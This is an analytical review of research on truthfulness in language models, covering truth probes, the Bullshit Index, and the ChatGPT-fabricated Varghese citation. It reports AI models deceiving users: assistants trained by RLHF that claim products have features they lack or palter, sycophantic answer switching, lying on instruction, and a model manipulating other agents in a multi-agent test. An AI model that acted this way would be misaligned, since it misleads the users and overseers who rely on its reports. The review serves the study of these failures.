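A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and changes them in a series of *layers*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that receives some of these numbers, but not the text, and learns to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. In an influential 2023 study, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained probes on five of the subjects and tested them on the sixth, to check that the probes had learned something more general than facts about particular subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that models represent truth *linearly*, meaning that true and false statements lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary in the space of activations. The direction across this boundary became known as a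 *truth direction*. Marks and Tegmark could make a model treat false statements as true by changing its activations along this direction.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method on LLaMA 30b, a larger model. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements on a new subject correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. When they negated statements about scientific facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes' accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. When the training set included the original facts and some negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53–60%.

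A probe might produce this pattern by detecting whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, regardless of how the sentence relates them. Levinstein and Herrmann worry more generally that researchers need undisputed facts to train and test probes, and that many other properties coincide with truth in such cases. For example, a true statement may also be easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. The worry is especially serious for language models, because a system trained on text could easily represent what people tend to write without representing whether it is true.

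Later work has partly answered the objection about negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on plain statements transferred to negated ones on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, although the paper's standard for success can be low. In its tests with "and" and "or", any result better than chance counts as a success.

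A probe's performance also depends on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they scored about 0 on the negated versions, and they did well on these only in the middle layers. The early activations may represent the fact before the model takes account of the "not". This can't be the whole explanation of Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed three of the last nine layers of their model.

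In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer across more varied kinds of statement, using Llama-3.3-70B and five categories: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one category scored above 0.95 on it and transferred well to the other four. They found some directions that work for every category and others that work for only one, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models have a single truth direction.

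The fiction and ethics categories also raise again the question of what the probes detect. The dataset counts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true because it happens in Tolkien's novel, and "I told the jury the correct information" as true because it describes good behavior. If one direction separates these sentences from their opposites and also separates correct chemistry from incorrect chemistry, it may represent something like agreement with well-regarded texts. Such agreement is an excellent guide to the truth on most questions, but a poor one when the texts share a mistake.

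### Four conditions for belief

An internal state can match the facts without being a belief. The width of a tree's rings tracks past rainfall, but the tree has no beliefs about rainfall. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a model's internal state belief-like. The more fully a state meets each condition, the more useful it is to describe it as a belief.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where it makes sense to start with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. *Coherence* requires the state to be consistent with logic and meaning. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup, and disbelieve that the cup isn't to the right of the dog. *Uniformity*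 requires that the state can be read the same way across subjects. A direction that meant "true" for geography and "false" for chemistry would fail. *Use* requires the model to draw on the state when it computes what to write.

Accuracy is the easiest condition to satisfy and the least informative by itself, since even Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate. Large models now do fairly well on coherence, at least for negation, and on uniformity across the five categories. The evidence about use is mixed. Marks and Tegmark's intervention suggests that a model uses a truth direction when labeling statements, but this result may not extend to answering questions.

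Ying's group tested this on 1,024 factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B. For each question, they compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and then pushed the activations along a truth direction. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's by 0.05 on average, which makes the right answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction, which works for every kind of statement, lowered it by 0.07. The effects were smallest when the model already favored the wrong answer, so the intervention mostly strengthened answers that were already right. The general direction therefore seems to have little role in producing true answers, which is the first sign of indifference in the output.

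Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions also don't require that the state be *supposed* to match the world, as an ordinary belief is. Accuracy shows only that the state usually does match it. Herrmann and Levinstein would probably accept this, because they aim to find states that are useful to treat as beliefs and are open to the possibility that models have none.

Still, the probe results are enough to reject the claim that nothing inside a large model distinguishes true statements from false ones, at least on settled topics. They are much less relevant to *Varghese*, because researchers train probes on statements that a model has had ample opportunity to learn about, and no document mentioned the invented case. At most, ChatGPT could have contained some sign that it had no information about it.

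### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have found a sign of this kind in later models. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", the Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, also examined how the model handles questions about people. The researchers identified *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features is active by default and promotes replies such as "I can't answer that". When a question mentions a famous name, features for known names suppress this group, and the model answers. So Claude says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a made-up person.

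The mechanism can misfire. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked the fact it needed. An exam candidate can make the same mistake by recognizing the name of a treaty and confidently describing a different one. The researchers could also cause such errors by artificially switching on the known-name features, which made Claude name a sport or game for Batkin.

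Javier Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Google's Gemma models in "Do I Know This Entity?", using names of films, songs, cities and sports players. Strengthening the features for known names made a chat model invent details about names it didn't know, and strengthening those for unknown names made it decline questions it could have answered. They had found these features in the pretrained model, before it was trained to decline questions. Models therefore seem to learn to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names in pretraining, and post-training seems to connect that distinction to refusal.

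These experiments count against a general claim that the output is indifferent to truth. Whether the model recognizes a name influences whether it answers, and changing this familiarity signal changes the answer. But the signal tracks familiarity rather than truth. In the Karpathy error, it governed the output but was too crude for the question, so the error doesn't show that the model had the right information and failed to use it.

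Hadas Orgad and colleagues describe a clearer example of unused information in "LLMs Know More Than They Show". They asked models the same questions many times and trained probes on the activations at the words that state the answer. For some questions, a model usually gave a wrong answer and only occasionally the right one, but a probe could pick out the right one. The activations contained information about which answer was correct, but the model's usual answer didn't reflect it.

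Comparing the model to a salesman who knows that the fridge is noisy and says otherwise may credit the model with too much, because the salesman can use his knowledge whenever he likes. In Orgad's experiments, the researchers extracted the information themselves, with a probe trained on answers that they had already marked right or wrong, and probes trained on one kind of task transferred poorly to others. This information does badly on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions of use and uniformity. That makes it weak evidence of a belief that the model ignores, though it is good evidence that better training or better software could get more right answers out of the same model.

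### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference in the output with a single number. For each statement they record p, the probability that the model gives to its being true, and y, the model's explicit claim, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average of p over the statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average over those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. The quantity r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, written for the case where one variable takes only two values.

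Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the other two false, then μ₁ is 0.9, μ₀ is 0.1, σ is 0.4 and q is 0.5, so the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it instead claims that one of the 0.9 statements and one of the 0.1 statements are true and the other two false, μ₁ and μ₀ are both 0.5, so the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

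A consistent liar reverses the honest pattern and calls the improbable statements true. The correlation is then −1, but the index ignores the sign, so the index is again 0. This fits Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters. Landes gives the example of a friend who wants people to think he is an insomniac and always understates his sleep. If he says he slept for three hours, anyone who knows his habit can infer that he slept for longer. If he had no idea how long he slept and picked three because it sounded low, they could infer nothing. A low index can therefore indicate either honesty or consistent lying, and Liang and colleagues use the sign of the correlation to tell them apart.

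The index also separates two kinds of false output. If a model repeats a popular misconception that it gives a high probability, it has made an honest mistake, and its claim counts towards a low index. If it repeats the misconception despite giving it a low probability, it is disregarding its own estimate.

### Training for satisfied customers

Liang's group tested the effect of RLHF in a simulated shop, where an assistant helps a user who can see the prices of three products but not their features. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, such as a television's ability to play 3D films. The assistant's information confirmed that the product had the feature, ruled it out, or left the question open. Another language model then judged what the assistant had told the user. The table gives the share of replies in which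 Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF trained it to please users.

| What the assistant's information said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b, an older model, changed in much the same way. The association between the information and the claim, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it became confused about it.

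The percentages support the first half of this better than the index does. The index is based on a correlation, which depends on how often a model says "true" as well as on how closely its claims follow its probabilities. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model claims "true" whenever p exceeds some threshold, so that its claims depend entirely on p. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.17 raises its share of "true" claims from 40% to 83% and its index from 0.15 to 0.35. In the table, with the three rows weighted equally, the share of "true" claims also rises from 40% to 83%. A lower threshold could therefore account for a good part of the increase in the index, even if the claims followed p as strictly as before.

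A salesman who calls a fridge quiet unless he is nearly certain that it's noisy has too little regard for the truth. But his claims still carry some information, while on Frankfurt's account a bullshitter's claims need not carry any. A model that always said "true" would be the plainest example of indifference, but the formula couldn't give it an index, because μ₀ is an average over the statements a model calls false, and this model would call none false.

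### Does the probability measure belief?

Liang's group obtain p by putting the question to the model in multiple-choice form and reading the probability of the first token of its reply. This is convenient, but it makes p another measure of the model's output. The index therefore compares the model's answer to a multiple-choice question with its answer to a customer. A gap between the two is worth knowing about, but the multiple-choice question is just another context, even if anyone who takes Dennett's intentional stance may find it natural to say that the model believes the answer it gives there. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its reply on anything in the prompt, so no prompt can get outside the conversation to what the model "really" thinks. They are just as doubtful about asking a model for its beliefs, because the reply will be a reasonable answer to the question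 but probably won't be based on the model's own states.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks the model to rate separately how defensible its answer is, which the paper treats as commitment, and how likely the answer is to be correct, which the paper treats as belief. This is better than treating a confident tone as a measure of belief, especially since some of the prompts tell the model to express maximum certainty. But both ratings are self-reports. A better test would check whether p meets the four conditions, for instance whether it stays the same when the question is rephrased, and whether changing the activations behind it changes what the assistant tells the user.

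The index can also be high for reasons other than indifference to truth. On a second benchmark, Liang and colleagues report 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, close to the maximum. (The correlations printed beside these figures, −0.48 and −0.13, are ten times too large to match them.) But they used only scenarios in which the assistant had bad news to disclose, such as an investment fund's high risks. If the truth hardly varies, a well-informed model's probabilities should hardly vary either, and the correlation will largely reflect noise. The scores therefore don't show that GPT-4o was almost completely indifferent to truth.

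### Four kinds of bullshit

Liang's group also counted four kinds of misleading language, using another language model as the judge. The table gives the increases they report after RLHF in the simulated shop, in BullshitEval (their own set of 2,400 scenarios for assistants in 100 roles) and in a set of political questions.

| Kind | Description | Shop | BullshitEval | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
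| Empty rhetoric | Flowery language without substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | True statements that give a false impression | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The increases are much larger in the shop, where the rewards favored a happy customer. People also find these categories hard to apply. In two studies with 1,500 participants in all, agreement between judges ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic judge matched the majority opinion 70–90% of the time, but the majority opinion doesn't mean much when individual judges agree so little.

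It is also odd to count paltering as indifference to truth. An assistant palters when it says a fund "has demonstrated strong returns" and leaves out the risks. A person who does this has to know which facts to leave out, so she pays at least as much attention to the truth as a liar does. According to Liang and colleagues, paltering was the most harmful of the four kinds after RLHF, and its estimated harm to the quality of users' purchases nearly doubled. If so, part of what their training produced was closer to skilled salesmanship than to Frankfurt's bullshit. A probe that flags false sentences may miss paltering, because the sentences are true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some openly available models can reliably mislead without stating a falsehood.

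### One verdict for each stage

The pretraining objective is indifferent to truth, but the representations of a model that has only been pretrained are not, because they already contain truth directions and distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The model's output follows the kind of document it is continuing. The same model may complete an encyclopedia entry correctly and extend a hoax, so whether truth governs the output depends on the prompt.

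Training on human approval can make what a model writes depend less on what it represents internally. The best evidence is the simulated shop, although it involves two small models trained for immediate satisfaction, not a commercial product. The *Machine Bullshit* project page also reports that the misleading behavior falls drastically if human raters see a simulation of what happens after the purchase before they give their rating. The cause therefore seems to be rewarding the customer's first impression, not using human feedback in general.

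Post-training may also change the representations. Ying's group studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked models science questions, then asked again with a note from a user who preferred a different answer and claimed, for example, to have a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary facts detected these switches with an AUROC of 0.74 in pretrained Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the two chat versions. The researchers suggest that post-training makes a model's activations during sycophantic lying less similar to those for other kinds of falsehood. But a switch may not be a lie, because the model may have given the new answer a higher probability after an apparent expert endorsed it. In that case, a good truth probe shouldn't have flagged the switch.

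Probes may be least reliable where training has changed a model most. *Did you lie*, a study of lie detectors, reports that the detectors work better on more capable models when the models are prompted to lie. Every detector that relies on activations or output probabilities does much worse when the lying comes from training. So if a probe finds no conflict between a heavily trained model's internal states and its statements, that is weak evidence that no conflict exists.

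When a model is trained on checked answers, its objective is no longer indifferent to truth on the questions the check covers. The training rewards the model for using the information that Orgad's probes found. It is less clear how far the benefit extends to unchecked questions. A chatbot that has learned to solve equations correctly may still guess a date when asked for an obscure person's birthday. Its developers can't reward the right date for every person in the world, but they can reward it for declining to answer when the name is unfamiliar.

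## When are "lie" and "fabrication" the right words?

A salesman who knows that a fridge is noisy and tells a customer that it's quiet is lying. On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying means telling another person something that you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is with his cousins, so he is lying by this definition, even though the comrade really is in the cemetery.

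Most false output doesn't meet the belief condition for lying. To lie about *Varghese*, ChatGPT would have had to represent the case as nonexistent, but it probably had no information about the case. Some philosophers set a weaker condition. Thomas Carson thinks it is enough that the speaker doesn't believe the statement, or thinks it is probably false. Seana Shiffrin holds that people who are agnostic about something but assert it without qualification are lying, which would make many of Frankfurt's bullshitters liars. A model that gives three birthdays for one man would count as agnostic only if it had considered when he was born and left the question open, and nobody has shown that it did.

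The other conditions for lying are also hard to apply to language models. On the standard view, making a statement requires intentions, and Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, sees no good reason to attribute any to chatbots, given how developers build them. The traditional definition also requires the speaker to believe that the addressee is a person. It is therefore not enough that a human user reads the text, and in many experiments the model converses with another program.

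Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. A witness afraid of a violent defendant may give false testimony without expecting anyone to believe it, and many philosophers would still call that lying. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) remarks that "intention" has no clear definition for language models, but that their lies share some hallmarks of human lies. For example, the lies are superficially plausible, and the models double down when questioned. Neither hallmark distinguishes a lie from a guess. The nonexistent case *Varghese* was superficially plausible, and ChatGPT said it was real when Schwartz asked.

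### Playing a liar

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) still use the language of belief and deceit, but they apply it to characters. They describe a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and this character can have beliefs and intentions that the software lacks.

People say false things because they are mistaken, because they want to deceive, or because they tend to make things up. Shanahan and colleagues think that only the last of these applies directly to a chatbot. But a chatbot can play a character who is mistaken. If its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may say that France, the 2018 winners, are the current champions, as an honest and well-informed person would have said in 2018. It can also play someone who wants to deceive, for instance when a user prompts it to sell used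 cars for more than they are worth.

They suggest telling these cases apart by generating the answer again. If the model is making things up, the new answers should differ in meaning, and if it is repeating a falsehood learned in training, they should agree. A deceiver's answers may agree too, but they should vary with the audience. Suppose one buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dishonest dealer has to mislead each buyer about a different thing, so a tester who plays both buyers can catch the deception.

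By this test, DeepSeek-V3 was making up the three dates it gave for one birthday. The test is less reliable for deception. A model instructed to lie may name a different wrong city each time, which looks like making things up. And a model that flatters its users may tell them different things without planning to deceive anyone.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before post-training, and they say it is unclear how well their picture applies afterwards. They also note that a chatbot playing twenty questions doesn't choose an object at the start, so the object may change if the player gives up and then regenerates the final answer. A liar needs something definite to hide, which this chatbot lacks. Shanahan and colleagues add that letting the chatbot write the object down in a hidden monologue would easily solve this. Today's reasoning models can use their intermediate text in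 this way, so they can at least have something definite to hide.

It also matters whether the audience knows about the role. An actor playing a liar normally deceives nobody, because the audience knows it is watching a play, but the car buyer doesn't know the chatbot is playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues accept that this will be little consolation to someone who has sent money to a real bank account. That person could reasonably blame whoever wrote the prompt.

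### Pretending that a chatbot speaks

The role-play account treats a chatbot's beliefs as pretend, and Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats its speech as pretend too. Many theories of language hold that words get their meaning from the speaker's intentions, the conventions the speaker follows, or the right causal links between the words and the world. Mallory argues that, on these theories, the output of chatbots at the time was "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". On his account, a chatbot's text prompts a user to imagine that someone has answered, much as a doll prompts a child to imagine a baby.

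People can learn real facts from such a game. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot can find it on a map, although Italy isn't a boot. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in the same way, by treating the marks on the screen as answers to our questions. How much we should trust the answers depends on how the device works.

Mallory argues mainly against the view that people who find meaning in a chatbot's text are deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, drew that conclusion when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to its simulated therapist. Mallory replies that if she had thought the program was a person, she would probably have worried about anyone switching it off at night. He thinks she was playing along and wanted privacy, as a theatregoer might while crying at a play. This reading is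 kinder, but delusion and play may not be the only possibilities. She could have thought the program's questions meant something without thinking it was alive, or she could have had no settled view.

On Mallory's account, "ChatGPT lied to Schwartz" could be true only within the game. Even there, the text doesn't settle whether it is, because it fits a dishonest clerk who knows that *Varghese* is fake as well as it fits a confused clerk who doesn't. In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, the philosopher Anthony Fisher extends the idea to responsibility, saying that AI agents are accountable for their output in the fiction but not in fact. The lawyers, whom Judge Castel penalized, were accountable in fact. Fisher wants developers to make it clear to users that the agent is a fictional individual.

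### Lies on request

Experiments can partly answer whether a model "knew better." If it gives the right answer in ordinary conditions and a wrong one when it has a reason to, the wrong answer wasn't due to missing information. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, put factual questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, with and without an instruction to lie, as in "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" They define the hallucination rate as the share of answers that are wrong without the instruction, and the lying rate as the share that are wrong with it.

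They then looked for the parts of the model responsible for lying, using questions that it normally got wrong less than 10% of the time but got wrong more than 90% of the time when told to lie. The model has 1,024 *attention heads*, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Switching off 12 of them reduced the lying rate to the level of the hallucination rate. In one example, the model was asked for made-up facts about Jeff Bezos and called him a line cook from New Orleans. Given the same request with 20 heads switched off, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

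A second method worked less completely. Huan and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that separated lying from honest answers. When the model was instructed to lie, pushing the activations towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to zero. The push towards honesty only slightly reduced accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge, from 61.3% to 59.7%.

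The answer about Bezos shows that the model could give the true answer but gave a different one when asked to. It is less clear that the 12 heads are for lying. They may carry the instruction to where the model computes its answer, so that without them the request has no effect. The researchers also report that the activations for ordinary mistakes resemble those for true answers more closely than the activations for lies do. But the mistakes and true answers came from honest prompts and the lies from dishonest ones, so the prompts may account for part of the difference.

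These answers also fail the traditional definition, because a user who asks for a lie and gets one isn't deceived. The same paper's sales test comes closer to meeting it. Over three rounds, a model playing a salesperson tries to sell a product with known faults to a buyer, under instructions that may reward dishonesty but don't ask for it. Making the salesperson more honest generally reduced its sales. The buyer was also a program, so no person was deceived, but a shop could easily use the same model to sell to real customers.

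Anthropic reported something similar about a commercial model in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In one test with several agents, when instructed to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly, the model manipulated or deceived the other participants more readily than earlier models did. "Error" is a poor word for this. It doesn't fit the jambalaya answer either, because the user asked for that answer. No single word for the cause can cover all false output, because words that imply a gap or a malfunction don't fit these cases and "lie" doesn't fit a made-up birthday.

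### Fabrication and falsification

Emsley's (2023) editorial *ChatGPT*, in *Schizophrenia*, the journal he edits, takes its terms from the rules on research misconduct. He was planning a study of brain changes in patients taking antipsychotic drugs, and ChatGPT suggested looking at the thalamus. He asked for supporting literature and received five references. One was a real study that wasn't about the thalamus, and he couldn't trace three of the others. When he told ChatGPT to check one of the incorrect references, it apologised and gave a "correct" one, which was also wrong, as was the next.

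Emsley calls these fabrications and falsifications, not hallucinations. The US Office of Research Integrity defines *fabrication* as making up data or results, and *falsification* as manipulating, changing or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. "Hallucination" covers both. *Varghese* is a fabrication, but its text is closer to falsification where it cites a real decision for something that the decision doesn't deal with. The distinction matters because a search exposes an invented source, while a reader has to open a real one to discover that it says something else. In a study that Emsley cites, Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked 115 references in medical articles that ChatGPT wrote, and found that 47% were invented, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were real and accurate. "Fabrication" alone would therefore cover only about half of the faulty references.

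In misconduct cases, the words are accusations. US rules require that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error. Emsley concedes that "confabulations" would be a better description if one assumes no malice, although he also compares ChatGPT to a colleague with *pseudologia fantastica*, or compulsive lying. But "fabrication" can also mean only that someone or something made the item up. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* uses it for the creation of sources, data, documents or testimonies that don't exist, and says that this implies no human-like intent to deceive. This sense is easy to apply, since anyone with access to the law reports can confirm that *Varghese* isn't in them, but it doesn't cover errors such as a wrong sum or a wrong date for a bridge.

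### Botshit and careless speech

A fabricated reference does little harm until someone relies on it. In *Beware of botshit*, Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer (2024) use "botshit" for the result of people uncritically using a chatbot's untruthful content. Mahony, in a university announcement of the article, reports the contrast with bullshit, which is inaccurate content that humans both develop and share. A chatbot's false paragraph therefore becomes botshit only when someone uses it, such as an employee who pastes it into a report without checking it.

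Hannigan and colleagues' examples include the two New York lawyers and a document that Google's chatbot Bard generated for an Australian Senate inquiry. The document, which nobody had checked, accused companies of involvement in scandals that never happened. Hannigan and colleagues base their advice to users on how much the truth of an answer matters and how easily someone can verify it. In *Mata* the truth mattered a great deal, and Avianca's lawyers could check the answer easily enough that they soon noticed the problem.

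On this definition, the lawyers produced botshit when they filed the brief unchecked, but ChatGPT didn't when it generated *Varghese*. The word fits less well once the lawyers stood by the cases, which Castel found they did in bad faith. That is worse than uncritical use, and closer to lying on Carson's loose definition than anything ChatGPT did. Castel does accuse one person of lying in his order, but not about the cases. LoDuca had asked for more time by saying he was going on holiday, when it was Schwartz who was going away.

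The term "botshit" makes users responsible for checking a model's output, which some of them can't do. A lawyer can look up a case, but a patient who asks about a drug interaction may have no good way to check the answer. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell focus instead on the companies that provide the models. They call the harm *careless speech*, meaning plausible, confident and apparently helpful output that contains inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They worry less about any single falsehood than about many small ones that gradually damage science, education and a society's shared stock of facts. After reviewing European law, they find that existing duties to tell the truth are limited and mostly specific to particular sectors, and they propose a broader one for providers.

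*Varghese* is an awkward example of careless speech, because it was a glaring falsehood that the other side caught. A better example would be a slightly wrong summary of a real case that a hundred lawyers copy and nobody checks. The lawsuit also arose in New York, and Castel did not rule on OpenAI's conduct, since the company wasn't a party. But "careless" has an advantage over "indifferent", because a company can be careless whatever one thinks about the minds of models. To apply the word, a court would have to decide how much care is enough. It might ask whether the provider could have trained its model to decline when it had no real case to offer, and how burdensome that would have been.

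## What does "incoherence" describe, and what does it miss?

Incoherence is often easier to find than a lie or a fabrication, because a reader only has to compare a model's statements with one another. This makes the word attractive when nobody has the answer to a question at hand. But people use it for at least four different failings, and a model can have some without the others.

### Four kinds of incoherence

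The parts of a *disjointed text* don't fit together, though each sentence might be fine in some other document. The invented *Varghese* opinion, for example, switches from one man's case to another's. A text can also be perfectly consistent and still be false throughout.

A *contradiction* is a set of statements that can't all be true. If a summary gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 and later as 1934, at least one of the dates is wrong, and a reader can tell without knowing anything about the bridge. Researchers seldom define hallucination this way. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 research papers with "hallucination" in the title and found only four that defined it as logical inconsistency within a single response.

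*Incoherent probabilities* break the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that the bridge opened before 1933 and, in reply to another prompt, 0.5 to the claim that it didn't. The two should add up to 1. Someone who treated these numbers as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first claim is true, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer spends $1.20 and gets $1 back no matter when the bridge opened. The software makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, but nothing forces a model's answers to two different prompts to be consistent.

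*Unstable answers* change when nothing relevant has changed. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for one birthday are an example, since only the random choice of tokens differed between tries. Deciding what is relevant takes some judgement. A model should name a different president if the user mentions that the year is 1995, but not if the user misspells a word.

Unstable answers don't require incoherent probabilities. A model that assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible dates breaks no rule of probability, yet repeated sampling will eventually produce all three. Its uncertainty may even be justified. But each answer states a single date, usually with no sign that the model also gave the other dates substantial probability.

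### Sentences and attitudes

Two sentences can contradict each other even if different authors wrote them and neither author is confused, so incoherence among sentences doesn't require a mind. Philosophers, however, usually apply the word to a person's attitudes. In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Alex Worsnip treats coherence among attitudes as one kind of rationality, separate from responding well to the evidence. A woman who intends to catch a train and believes she must leave now to catch it, but doesn't intend to leave, is incoherent whether or not the timetable supports her belief. On Worsnip's account, attitudes are incoherent when having them all involves a tendency to give up at least one once you see clearly that you have them. This account presupposes someone who has the attitudes.

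Calling a model's *answers* incoherent assumes very little about the model, and it doesn't identify a cause or blame anyone. Calling the *model* incoherent may imply that a single believer gave all the answers. But if Shanahan and colleagues are right that a chatbot plays characters, two conflicting answers may belong to two characters.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* goes from describing a model's answers to describing its beliefs when it takes incompatible answers to indicate "the absence of a stable underlying semantic belief". Unstable answers are evidence against a settled belief, but stable answers are much weaker evidence for one, because something without beliefs, such as a stopped clock, can also give the same answer every time.

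### Measuring unstable answers

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues at Oxford published in *Nature* in 2024, measures the instability of a model's answers. In their example, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D, a different variant of the same protein, even though the prompt is the same.

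The method has three steps. First, the software asks the model the same question several times (ten in the main tests), with enough randomness for the answers to differ.

It then groups the answers by meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" mean the same thing, so counting them as three answers would greatly overstate the model's uncertainty. A second language model compares two answers by judging whether each implies the other, given the question. The implication must hold both ways, since "1 October 1998" implies "1998" but not the reverse.

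Finally, the software computes the *entropy* of the groups, which is larger when the answers spread more evenly over more meanings:

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simply counting the answers works about as well. Counting is also possible when a chatbot's probabilities aren't available.

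Suppose five of ten answers about the bridge give 1932, three give 1934 and two give 1936. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or about 1.03 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.45 here. If all ten answers give 1936, they form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. This holds whether or not the bridge opened in 1936, because the formula doesn't take into account whether the answers are true.

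When the entropy is high, a chatbot can decline to answer, warn the user or look up the answer. But the entropy depends on how the software groups the answers, and the grouping can go wrong. When asked when a British broadcaster's digital service launched, LLaMA 2, an older model, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both answers were right, but the software put them in separate groups and predicted a confabulation.

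### Results in 2024 and later versions

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer looks more certain than a random incorrect one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations.

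Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of one person can differ by mentioning different things. The researchers had GPT-4 write about 21 moderately well-known people, split the biographies into 150 factual claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then measured how much GPT-4's new answers to those questions varied. This variation predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

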